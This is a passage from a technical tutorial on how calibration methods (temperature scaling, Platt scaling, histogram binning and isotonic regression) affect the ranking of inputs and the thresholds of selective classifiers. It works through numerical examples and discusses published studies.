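$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With two classes, temperature scaling replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta/T$. A larger $\Delta$ gives a higher score at every temperature, so temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs. It can change the ranking when there are three or more classes.

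Take $T = 2$, which halves the logits. A score of 0.80 corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 1.386, and half of that gives a score of 0.667. The ten scores become 0.909, 0.850, 0.813, 0.750, 0.704, 0.667, 0.604, 0.577, 0.551 and 0.525. Their mean falls from 0.796 to 0.695, close to the classifier's accuracy of 0.70. (The temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on these ten predictions is about 2.2.)

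After rescaling, average confidence is also close to accuracy within each half of the ranking. It falls from 0.932 to 0.805 for the five most confident predictions, whose accuracy is 0.80, and from 0.660 to 0.585 for the other five, whose accuracy is 0.60. With these two groups as the bins, ECE drops from 0.096 to 0.010.

The wrong predictions still rank third, seventh and ninth. To answer 60% of the inputs, the operator now sets the threshold at 0.667 instead of 0.80, and the system answers the same six inputs with the same error. AURC is still 0.212. Leaving the threshold at 0.80 would reduce coverage to 30%, which is a different operating point on the same curve.

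The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), improves from 0.215 to 0.203. A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, according to *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn. The score also improves with discrimination, which is how well the confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. But discrimination depends only on which inputs share a score, and a rank-preserving map doesn't change that, so the whole improvement here comes from calibration.

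### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, an older method that temperature scaling simplifies, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

To calibrate a confidence score, the developer can take $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, the inverse of the S-shaped function, and choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the right and wrong predictions on held-out data. If $a$ is positive, $q$ rises strictly with $s$ and the accepted inputs don't change. Fitting the curve to the ten predictions gives $a = 0.37$, $b = 0.22$ and new scores from 0.87 down to 0.57 in the original order. A negative $a$ would reverse the order, which happens when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy, and the reversal then improves the ranking.

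In its usual two-class form, Platt scaling takes $z$ to be the logit of the positive class and outputs that class's probability. The confidence is then $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. The condition of oddness matters here because a nonzero $b$ can change the order of the confidences. For example, if one input has a logit of 2 and another has −1.5, the confidences are 0.88 in "positive" and 0.82 in "negative". With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the logits become 1 and −2.5, and the confidences become 0.73 and 0.92, so the second input now ranks above the first. An input with a logit of 0.5 would change its predicted label. The method still preserves the order of the inputs by their probability of being positive, but a selective classifier ranks them by confidence in the predicted label.

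scikit-learn recommends Platt scaling, which it calls the sigmoid method, to users who want to keep the ranking and the area under the ROC curve exactly as they were. The recommendation is correct for the ranking by positive-class probability and for a single trained classifier. By default, however, the library's calibration routine trains several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data, calibrates each copy separately, and averages their probabilities. The average is not a function of any one classifier's score, so it can rank inputs differently from all of them. A user who wants only a rescaling has to switch this option off or supply a classifier that is already trained.

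### Good calibration with no ranking, and the reverse

A constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on the ten predictions, but like the constant 0.8 in the first section, it can't help decide which inputs to abstain on. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) make the same point with a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of all days.

A second score, with 0.52 for each right prediction and 0.51 for each wrong one, produces the oracle ordering but is badly calibrated. Its ECE is 0.183 when both values fall in the same bin. This understates the miscalibration, because predictions at 0.52 are always right and those at 0.51 are always wrong. With a separate bin for each value, ECE would be 0.489.

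The second score is much easier to repair. Mapping 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0 makes its calibration perfect, and the inputs keep their order because the map is strictly increasing on the scores that occur. No function of the constant score can repair it, because any such function gives every input the same number.

*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proposes estimating probabilities by first finding an accurate ranking and then finding the transformation that converts it into probabilities. The paper shows that a calibrated score with the best possible ranking must equal the true probabilities. In selective prediction, these are the probabilities that the classifier is right. Calibrating a given score does only the second of these steps.

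### Histogram binning and ties

Histogram binning, as Guo and colleagues describe it, is a calibration method that divides the range of scores into bins and gives every input in a bin the same new score. For a confidence score, the new score is the fraction of held-out predictions in that bin that were right.

With two bins of five, the first five of the ten predictions all get 0.8 and the last five all get 0.6. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions, but a threshold can now produce only 0%, 50% or 100% coverage. To answer 20% of the inputs, the system has to choose two of the five that share the top score. One of these five is wrong, so if the system chooses at random, its expected risk is 0.2, compared with zero under the original scores.

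At 30% coverage, the ties lower the expected risk. The original ranking always included the confident error in third place, for a risk of 1/3, while a random choice from the top five has an expected risk of 0.2. Averaged over all coverages, though, the ties increase the risk, and the expected AURC rises from 0.212 to 0.235. AUROC is 13/21 both before and after binning, if each tied pair counts as half, as is usual.

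Histogram binning can also reverse the order, because the fraction of correct predictions in a bin need not rise with the score. With five bins of two inputs each, the new scores from the top bin to the bottom are 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The fifth and sixth inputs, both classified correctly, now rank above the third and fourth. At 40% coverage, the risk on these ten inputs falls from 25% to zero, but only because the method used their labels to set the scores.

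With more than two classes, developers usually bin each class's scores separately and then predict the class with the highest new score. This can change the predicted labels. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods often did so and lowered accuracy.

Ties also arise without calibration. In 32-bit arithmetic, the S-shaped function used above returns exactly 1 for every argument above about 17, so very confident predictions can become tied although the exact function is strictly increasing. Rabanser and Papernot bound the loss from ties by $\kappa/n$, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of inputs with the same score and $n$ is the size of the test set. This bound is too small at low coverage. Suppose that five of 100 inputs tie for the top score and only one of the five is classified correctly. If the original order placed that input first, the risk when answering one input was zero.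 Choosing at random among the five raises the expected risk to 80%, but the bound on the increase is only 5%. Selective risk is an average over the answered inputs, so the number answered should replace $n$ in the denominator.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much ties hurt performance on a related task, choosing the best of several responses to a prompt. The language model GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of the compared pairs had equal scores. With four responses per prompt, picking the top-scoring response and breaking ties at random achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Even when the scores differed, the higher-scoring response was the better one according to the reference labels only 67.6% of the time.

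Landesberg then asked the same model to compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate these figures. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores were tied but the reference labels were not, the direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So the model could often distinguish responses that it had scored equally. Rescaling the scores couldn't have recovered this information, because any function gives equal scores equal values.

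### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins and forbids reversals. It looks for new scores $\hat f_i$ that are as close as possible to the outcomes $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and never fall as the original score rises:

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat f_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f_i \ge \hat f_j \ \text{ whenever } \ s_i \ge s_j$$

The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm finds the solution. It lists the outcomes from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a higher-scoring group of outcomes has a lower average than the group just below it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives them their combined average. It repeats this until no such pairs remain.

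On the ten predictions, the error at 0.95 ranks above three right predictions at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The algorithm pools these four and gives each a score of 0.75. The four lowest inputs, two right and two wrong, get 0.5, and the top two, both right, get 1. The result is a step function with three levels. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) calls the number of levels the complexity number of the fit. If all three errors were at the top of the ranking, the algorithm would pool all ten inputs and give each a score of 0.7.

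The table gives the expected selective risk when the system breaks ties at random.

| Coverage | Original scores | Two equal bins | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| 40% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 60% | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.286 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 80% | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
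| 90% | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.278 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| AURC | 0.212 | 0.235 | 0.157 |

At 30% coverage the system answers the two inputs at level 1 and one of the four at level 0.75. The expected number of errors is 0.25, so the expected risk is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for the original order. In this table, isotonic regression is never worse than the original order and is much better at several coverages.

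### The convex hull of the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve of a confidence score plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong predictions accepted as the threshold falls. AUROC is the area under this curve. *ROC Analysis for Ranking and Probability Estimation* (Flach, 2007) explains how to draw the curve from a ranked list. It starts at the bottom left and moves up for each correct prediction, right for each wrong one, and diagonally for each group of tied inputs. Rescaling the scores therefore leaves the curve unchanged if it preserves their order and ties.

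The original ten scores produce a staircase that climbs two steps, moves across for the confident error, and climbs three more before the next error. Its convex hull is the shape of a string pulled tight over the staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. The hull spans the notch left by the confident error with one straight diagonal segment. A group of tied inputs produces a diagonal segment, and this one covers exactly the four inputs that isotonic regression merged.

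Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that calibrating with Pool Adjacent Violators is always equivalent to taking the convex hull. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model with a Monotonic Likelihood Ratio*, gave a direct proof while studying how to estimate the curves of observers such as radiologists. The equivalence holds because a segment's slope rises with the fraction of correct predictions in it. The hull's slopes never rise from left to right, and neither do the isotonic levels going down the ranking, so both procedures merge inputs wherever the fractions are in the wrong order.

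The hull never lies below the curve, so AUROC cannot fall on the data used for the fit. In the example it rises from 0.62 to 0.74. Where the hull touches the curve, the two scores have the same selective risk, which is why their values in the table are equal at 20%, 60% and 80% coverage.

### Why the gain may not carry over to new data

This guarantee applies to the calibration data, whose labels determine which inputs to merge. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on its fitting data, however poor the original score. The ten predictions also have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, but two right answers are not enough to show that a score above 0.97 guarantees a right prediction.

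The same paper shows that as the calibration set grows, the fitted curve converges to the convex hull of the curve for the whole population of inputs. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, the population curve has no notches to fill, so isotonic regression brings no lasting improvement in ranking. The notches in a finite sample are then due to chance, and merging inputs across them discards real information.

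Suppose new inputs arrive with the same ten original scores, and the true accuracy at each score equals its temperature-scaled value: 0.909 for the top input, 0.850 for the next, and so on. The original order is then the best possible, and its expected risk at 30% coverage is 14.2%. Isotonic regression gave four of the inputs the same score, so a system using the isotonic scores chooses its third input at random from those four, and its expected risk is 16.9%. The isotonic scores therefore increase risk slightly here, although they appeared to reduce it fourfold on the calibration data.

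A lasting gain requires a score that really is less accurate in some higher range than in a lower one. This seems to be true of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the convolutional network from the previous section, because its error rate rose when it classified only the images it was most confident about. Merging those images with less confident ones would reduce the risk at the left end of the curve. The improvement would be limited, though, because isotonic regression can replace a wrong order with a random one but can't recover the right one. The highest level of an isotonic fit equals the best accuracy that the original score reaches at any coverage on the calibration data, so a network whose error rate never drops below 5% there would not get below 5% after the fit either.

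According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression performs as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 calibration examples, but tends to overfit small datasets. The ties it produces can also change the area under the ROC curve, though the documentation describes such changes as within the uncertainty of the model's predictions. This is reasonable for a summary over the whole curve, but less so for a system that answers only a few inputs, most of which have tied scores.

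Rabanser and Papernot write that isotonic regression and histogram binning preserve the ordering of the scores, and conclude that the accepted inputs are identical. This is nearly right for isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two inputs but can give them the same score. Berta and colleagues therefore describe it as preserving the order only partially. Both claims are wrong for histogram binning, which can reverse the order of inputs as well as create ties. Later in the same discussion, Rabanser and Papernot themselves advise against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each bin.

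When isotonic regression creates ties, a developer can break them with the original score. The system then accepts inputs in their original order and uses the isotonic value only as the reported probability. This removes the random choices between tied inputs, along with any improvement in the curve that came from them. With histogram binning, the same rule restores the order within each bin, but any bins that calibration put in reverse order stay reversed.

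## Temperature scaling with three or more classes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how a selective classifier ranks different inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP), even though it keeps the classes of each input in the same order. A system that answers the 70% of inputs with the highest MSP may therefore answer a different 70% after calibration.

### MSP as a function of the gaps

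Take one input, and let $z_{\text{top}}$ be its largest logit. Each of the other $K-1$ classes is a rival that trails by a gap $g_k = z_{\text{top}} - z_k$. At temperature $T$, the softmax probability of the predicted class is $e^{z_{\text{top}}/T}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_k/T}$ over all classes. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{z_{\text{top}}/T}$ gives

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} e^{-g_k/T}}$$

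For the cat photograph from the first section, the gaps are 1 and 2, and the sum grows from 0.503 at $T = 1$ to 0.974 at $T = 2$.

Each rival class adds a term between 0 and 1 to the sum, and closer rivals add larger terms. The input with the smaller sum has the higher MSP.

With two classes the sum has the single term $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which is why the ten predictions kept their order when their logits were halved. The new score is then a function of the old one:

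$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s_1}{s_1}\right)^{1/T}}$$

This rises strictly with $s_1$, so it is a rank-preserving map.

With three classes, the MSP after temperature scaling is not a function of the MSP before it. Suppose one input has two rival classes, each with a logit 1 below the top class's, and another input has one rival 0.307 below and a second so far below that its effect is negligible. At $T = 1$ both inputs have an MSP of 0.576, but at $T = 2$ the first has an MSP of 0.452 and the second 0.538. A function of MSP would have to give both inputs the same new score. If the first input's MSP had been slightly higher at $T = 1$, scaling would have reversed their order.

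### Two inputs that change places

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with a wider initial difference. Their first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, so both gaps are 1. Their second has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so the gaps are 0.1 and 3. They compare the two inputs at $T = 1$ and $T = 3$. The other rows of the table come from the formula.

| Temperature | MSP of the first input | MSP of the second input | Higher |
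|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.549 | first |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 | first |
| 1.72 | 0.472 | 0.472 | equal |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 | second |
| 10 | 0.356 | 0.366 | second |

Raising the temperature pushes every rival's term towards 1. At $T = 1$ the term for the second input's close rival is already 0.905, so it can grow by less than 0.1, while the first input's terms are only 0.368 each. At $T = 3$ the first input's terms are 0.717 each, for a total of 1.433, and the second input's terms are 0.967 and 0.368, for a total of 1.335.

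If a system had to answer exactly one of these two inputs, it would answer the first at $T = 1$ and the second at $T = 3$. Which choice is better depends on whether the network makes more mistakes when one other logit is very close to the largest or when two are moderately close, and the logits alone don't show this.

### Very low and very high temperatures

As $T$ approaches 0, all the terms shrink, but the nearest rival's term shrinks most slowly and eventually outweighs the others combined. Write $m$ for the margin, the gap between the top two logits. The sum is at least $e^{-m/T}$, which is the nearest rival's own term, and at most $(K-1)e^{-m/T}$, because no rival contributes more than the nearest one. Input A therefore has the smaller sum, and so the higher MSP, whenever

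$$m_A - m_B > T \ln(K-1)$$

The right-hand side vanishes as $T$ approaches 0, so at low temperatures MSP orders inputs by their margins. When $K = 2$, the logarithm is zero and the inequality reduces to the two-class result, in which the input with the larger margin has the higher MSP at every temperature.

At high temperatures $e^{-g/T}$ is close to $1 - g/T$. Substituting this into the formula, and writing $\bar z$ for the mean of all $K$ logits, gives

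$$s_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

As the temperature grows, all scores approach $1/K$, and the small differences that remain depend on the top logit minus the mean logit. Every other class therefore counts equally, including those with almost no probability before scaling.

In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the margins are 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so the first ranks higher at very low temperatures. The top logit exceeds the mean logit by 0.667 for the first input and 1.033 for the second, so the second ranks higher at very high temperatures. Their order must therefore reverse at some temperature in between.

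A fitted temperature is usually far from either extreme, but with many classes even a modest change can matter. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives 990 of the 1,000 classes logits that are 10 below the top one. Together these classes add 0.045 to the sum at $T = 1$. At $T = 1.5$ they add 1.26, more than the 1 that a rival tied with the predicted class would add. Two photographs with equally close rivals can therefore get very different scores because of classes that neither resembles.

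### Are swaps too rare to matter?

Rabanser and Papernot think that such changes in rank are negligible. Two inputs swap ranks only at a temperature where their sums are equal, and they argue that the sums are equal only at isolated temperatures, if at all, and only when the logits are "finely tuned". They conclude that temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset of inputs".

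They are right that the crossings are isolated, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because two inputs that cross stay in their new order until they cross again. The pair in the example has equal scores only at $T = 1.72$, but it is in the opposite order at every higher temperature. Fitting $T = 1.8$, 2 or 5 therefore reverses the pair, while fitting 1.5 does not. In general, temperature scaling reverses a pair exactly when the pair crosses an odd number of times between $T = 1$ and the fitted temperature.

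A crossing also doesn't require finely tuned logits. With three classes and no ties, two inputs cross exactly once if their order by margin (the low-temperature limit) disagrees with their order by top logit minus mean logit (the high-temperature limit), and never cross if the two orders agree. The difference between the two sums combines four exponentials in $1/T$, and an extension of Descartes' rule of signs shows that it can be zero at no more than one positive, finite temperature. A single crossing reverses the order, so it occurs exactly when the two limits disagree. With four or more classes, a pair can cross more than once.

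If all four gaps were independent draws from the same uniform distribution, the two extremes would disagree on the order of one pair of inputs in six, and each such pair would cross at some temperature. The gaps of a trained network don't follow that distribution, and many crossings would lie outside the interval between 1 and the fitted temperature, so the calculation doesn't predict how many swaps occur in practice. It does show that slightly changing the logits would not usually remove a crossing.

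The inequality for margins implies that two inputs cannot swap places in the ranking if their margins differ by more than $\ln(K-1)$ times the larger of 1 and the fitted temperature. At a fitted temperature of 1.5, this threshold is 1.04 with three classes, 3.3 with ten and 10.4 with 1,000. The guarantee is therefore useful when there are only a few classes but rules out hardly any swaps on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

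The number of swaps and their effect have to be measured. A swap changes AUROC only if one of the two predictions is right and the other wrong, and swaps in opposite directions cancel. AUROC can therefore change little even when many predictions are reordered. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling left E-AURC largely unchanged on CIFAR-100, which supports a modest version of their view.

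### 523 ImageNet classifiers

The largest test, by Galil and colleagues, gave a more favourable result. They took 523 trained classifiers from two public repositories and used MSP as the confidence score. They fitted one temperature per classifier on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with every class represented in proportion, and tested on the remaining 45,000. Since the predictions stayed the same, any change in AUROC had to come from a change in how the images ranked by confidence.

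Temperature scaling improved both AUROC and selective prediction for most of the classifiers. Galil and colleagues call the improvement consistent and large, but they plot it for each classifier and give no average in the text. Before scaling, the classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The weakest families gained the most and closed most of the gap with the middling ones, but the order of the families changed little. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) reported the same pattern for 484 classifiers, but it is an earlier version of the same study and so is not independent evidence.

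Classifiers whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, meaning they had been underconfident, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. ECE showed no such pattern. Temperature scaling even worsened the ECE of some classifiers, because fitting minimises the negative log-likelihood rather than ECE. Galil and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide case by case whether to use temperature scaling.

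The behaviour at extreme temperatures suggests a reason for the pattern. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the classes that score closest to the top class, and raising it gives more weight to the hundreds of classes with much lower scores. If mistakes on ImageNet mostly come from confusing a few similar classes, lowering the temperature should improve the ranking. This explanation is a conjecture that Galil and colleagues did not test.

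### Calibration methods that damage the ranking

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that most popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction, their name for separating right predictions from wrong ones by confidence.

Most of the methods in their comparison act during training. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 1. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Zhu and colleagues tested these and two other methods on four kinds of network. Their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 include the following averages:

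| Training method | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | Errors accepted when 95% of right predictions are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 0.0133 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 0.0083 | 45.9% |

Label smoothing more than doubled AURC by making the ranking worse. Lower accuracy can't explain the increase, because the oracle's area (AURC minus E-AURC) is about 0.002 for both ordinary training and label smoothing, which corresponds to an error rate of about 6%.

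When the threshold was low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions (the last column), however, the mixup network accepted fewer errors than the ordinary one. The same was true of the other three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Mixup seems to leave more errors among the most confident predictions but to separate errors from correct predictions slightly better among the least confident. A system that abstains on very few inputs might therefore benefit from mixup.

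None of this is evidence about temperature scaling, because training with label smoothing produces a different network with different logits. Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling separately and found that it did not improve failure prediction. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, repeated the finding and extended it to methods for detecting inputs from unknown classes, many of which also made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The two studies come from the same group, so the second is not an independent replication.

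Their explanation is that calibration lowers confidence on all predictions, leaving right and wrong ones less well separated. But temperature scaling can move scores closer together without changing their order. In the ten-input example from earlier sections, average confidence is 0.066 higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Halving the logits reduces this difference to 0.056 without changing the order. At matched coverage, reduced separation harms selective prediction only if the order also gets worse. The AUROC figures show that the order did get worse with mixup and label smoothing.

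Rabanser and Papernot present the two groups' findings as conflicting, but they may be compatible. Conventionally trained networks are often overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found, and an overconfident network gets a temperature above 1. Galil and colleagues also saw little benefit in that range. Their gains came mainly from underconfident classifiers, and public repositories contain many networks trained with methods that restrain confidence. For example, six of the seven training recipes they list for vision transformers include label smoothing. To settle the question, someone would have to compare fitted temperatures and changes in AUROC across networks that differ only in how they were trained.

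### Evidence from 2026

Two newer studies measured the effect of temperature on ranking, although neither set out to repeat the earlier experiments. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, compared confidence scores in small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. As part of this work, Cacioli took ten trained networks, divided their logits by temperatures from 1 to 30, and recomputed AUROC on 1,280 test images. The average fell at every step:

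| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.784 |

The networks were right on about 78.5% of the images, which gives roughly 276,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The fall from 0.841 to 0.830 at $T = 2$ means that a net total of about 3,000 of these pairs went from the correct order to the wrong one. At $T = 30$ the net total is about 16,000. The full number of swaps could be much higher, because swaps in opposite directions cancel in these figures. These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that temperature reorders a vanishingly small subset of inputs.

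Cacioli scored images by the difference between the two largest softmax probabilities, not by MSP. The two scores always rank inputs identically with two classes, but they can differ with ten. At very high temperatures, the difference orders images by the margin between the top two logits, so the plateau near 0.784 shows roughly how well that margin ranks them. MSP approaches the same order at very low temperatures. For these networks, then, the margin ranks images less well than a score that also takes the other classes into account, so a very low temperature would be a poor choice for MSP. The evidence is also limited because the temperature test was not preregistered, and Cacioli chose the range of temperatures to study the effect of logit size, not to calibrate the networks.

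An early-exit network has several classifiers at different depths and stops computing as soon as one of them is confident enough. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures to calibrate these classifiers and measured how well MSP identified the inputs on which it was right to stop, using an AUROC-type score averaged over the classifiers.

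| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC-type score before | AUROC-type score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Calibration improved greatly, but ranking improved only slightly. The values are rounded to two decimals, so a reported gain of 0.01 could be anywhere from just above 0 to just under 0.02.

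Kubaty and colleagues' target also differs from correctness. They count stopping as right if the current classifier is correct, or if neither it nor any later classifier would be correct, since further computation would then be wasted. A score that gives low confidence to inputs none of these classifiers would get right does well in selective prediction but badly on this target. The results show that a fitted temperature can change the order of inputs, but not how much it would improve a risk-coverage curve.

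In another experiment, Kubaty and colleagues deliberately worsened the calibration of MSDNet by multiplying its fitted temperatures by 0.3. The resulting overconfident network had a much higher ECE than the calibrated one, but a better AUROC-type score and better accuracy for the same amount of computation. So the temperature that gave the best probabilities did not give the best ranking.

### When the ordering survives

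Temperature scaling exactly preserves the order of classes within a single input, however many classes there are. With two classes, it also preserves the order of inputs by MSP, provided that every input gets the same temperature. A temperature that varies between inputs, or a method that rescales each input's logits to a common size, can reorder inputs even with two classes. Rounding can also matter, because a temperature above 1 can separate very confident predictions whose MSPs had been rounded to 1.

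If the confidence score is the margin between the top two logits rather than MSP, temperature scaling preserves the order of inputs for any number of classes. Dividing all logits by $T$ divides every margin by $T$, so their order stays the same.

For MSP with three or more classes, the statement is at best an approximation. It is a good one if the fitted temperature is close to 1, because few crossings can lie in a short interval. It is also good if, for nearly every input, only one class besides the top one has non-negligible probability at both temperatures, since MSP then depends almost entirely on the margin. Even when the approximation is poor, the net effect on AUROC may be small, as it was for the early-exit networks.

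The statement is false as a general claim about MSP with three or more classes, and so is the stronger claim that temperature scaling can never move a risk-coverage curve. A developer can check a particular system by sorting a set of inputs by MSP at $T = 1$ and at the fitted temperature, then comparing the inputs accepted at the intended coverage. The developer needs labels only to find out whether the newly accepted inputs have fewer errors than the ones they replaced.

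## Setting the threshold: where calibration does matter

If an operator calibrates a classifier but leaves the threshold at 0.8, the system can answer a different set of inputs even though their ranking has not changed. Before calibration, six of the ten predictions from earlier sections score at least 0.8. One of the six is wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1/6. After temperature scaling with $T = 2$, only three predictions score at least 0.8. One of the three is wrong, so coverage falls to 30% and selective risk rises to 1/3.

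The system has moved to a worse point on the same curve because its three remaining predictions include the confident error ranked third. If risk rose steadily with coverage, the stricter threshold would have reduced risk. With an underconfident classifier, calibration raises the scores, and the system answers more inputs. Comparing error rates before and after calibration at the same numerical threshold therefore compares two operating points of the same ranking.

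### Four ways to choose a threshold

| What the operator fixes | How the threshold follows | Does a rank-preserving map change who gets an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A number, such as 0.8 | It is the number itself | Yes, if any score crosses the number |
| A coverage, such as 60% | Lower it until the system answers 60% of inputs | No |
| A limit on selective risk | Find the highest coverage within the limit | No, if labelled data decide; usually yes, if the operator reads the risk off the scores |
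| The cost of an abstention | Minimise the total cost of errors and abstentions | No, if labelled data decide; usually yes, if the operator reads the threshold off the costs |

An operator can set a threshold to meet a coverage target without labels, because this only requires counting how many inputs reach the threshold. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows that if the operator sets the threshold on $\eta$ unlabelled inputs, the probability that true coverage falls short of the target by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2}$. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of falling short by five percentage points or more is below 1%.

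### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $d$ and a right answer costs nothing. If a prediction has correctness probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$ and abstaining costs $d$. Answering is at least as cheap when $1-p \le d$, which gives Chow's rule:

$$\text{answer if } p \ge 1 - d$$

The total cost is a sum over inputs, so taking the cheaper option on each input minimises the total. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs €50 and a manual review costs €5, then $d = 0.1$ and the system should answer when $p$ is at least 0.9. With two classes, the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system that predicts it should never abstain if $d$ is above 0.5.

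With $d = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. If the temperature-scaled scores of the ten inputs are their true correctness probabilities, the classifier answers three inputs under Chow's rule, with an expected total loss of 1.83. With the same threshold on the original, overconfident scores, it answers six. The three extra answers have expected losses of 0.250, 0.296 and 0.333, while abstaining would add only 0.2 each, so the expected total rises to 2.11. On the ten observed labels, however, the overconfident scores give the lower total, 1.8 compared with 2.4, because all three extra predictions happened to be right.

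A calibrated score need not equal the correctness probability, but if it is the only information available about an input, answering when it reaches $1-d$ still minimizes expected loss. With the calibrated but constant score of 0.7 and $d = 0.2$, the system abstains on every input, for an average loss of 0.2. A score that perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones would reduce the average loss to 0.06, because the system would abstain only on the 30% of inputs it gets wrong.

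### What calibration buys

With a calibrated score, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs. If manual review becomes cheaper and $d$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.9 without any new labeled data. The costs can also differ between inputs, so a medical question may need a higher score than a trivia question before the classifier answers it. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the threshold will be right, because ECE is an average and the score may still be badly off near the threshold.

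Calibration also makes it possible to forecast selective risk without labels, by averaging $1-s$ over the inputs the system answers. For the five most confident of the ten predictions, whose observed risk is 20%, the original scores forecast 6.8% and the temperature-scaled scores 19.5%. (The second forecast is so close partly because $T = 2$ is near the best temperature for these same labels.)

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that if the probabilities are calibrated and the system abstains whenever its confidence is below $1-\tau$, its accuracy on the inputs it answers is at least $1-\tau$. The true accuracy is usually higher, because most accepted inputs score above the threshold. With the scaled scores and a threshold of 0.8, the forecast risk is 14.3%, below the 20% that the guarantee allows. An operator who only needs the average risk to stay below 20% can lower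 the threshold to 0.704 and answer five inputs instead of three. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the two extra inputs, because it limits the risk of each answer and not just the average.

An uncalibrated score can produce the same decisions if the operator knows the equivalent threshold. A scaled score of 0.8 corresponds to an original score of 0.941, and either threshold accepts the same three inputs. The operator can find such a threshold directly from labelled data by computing the total cost at every possible cutoff and choosing the cutoff with the lowest total. With $d = 0.2$, answering only the top two of the ten labelled inputs gives the lowest total cost, 1.6, whichever version of the scores the operator uses. Calibration therefore has no advantage over tuning the threshold on labels for a single fixed abstention cost, but one calibration fit works for every abstention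 cost.

### A guarantee on selective risk

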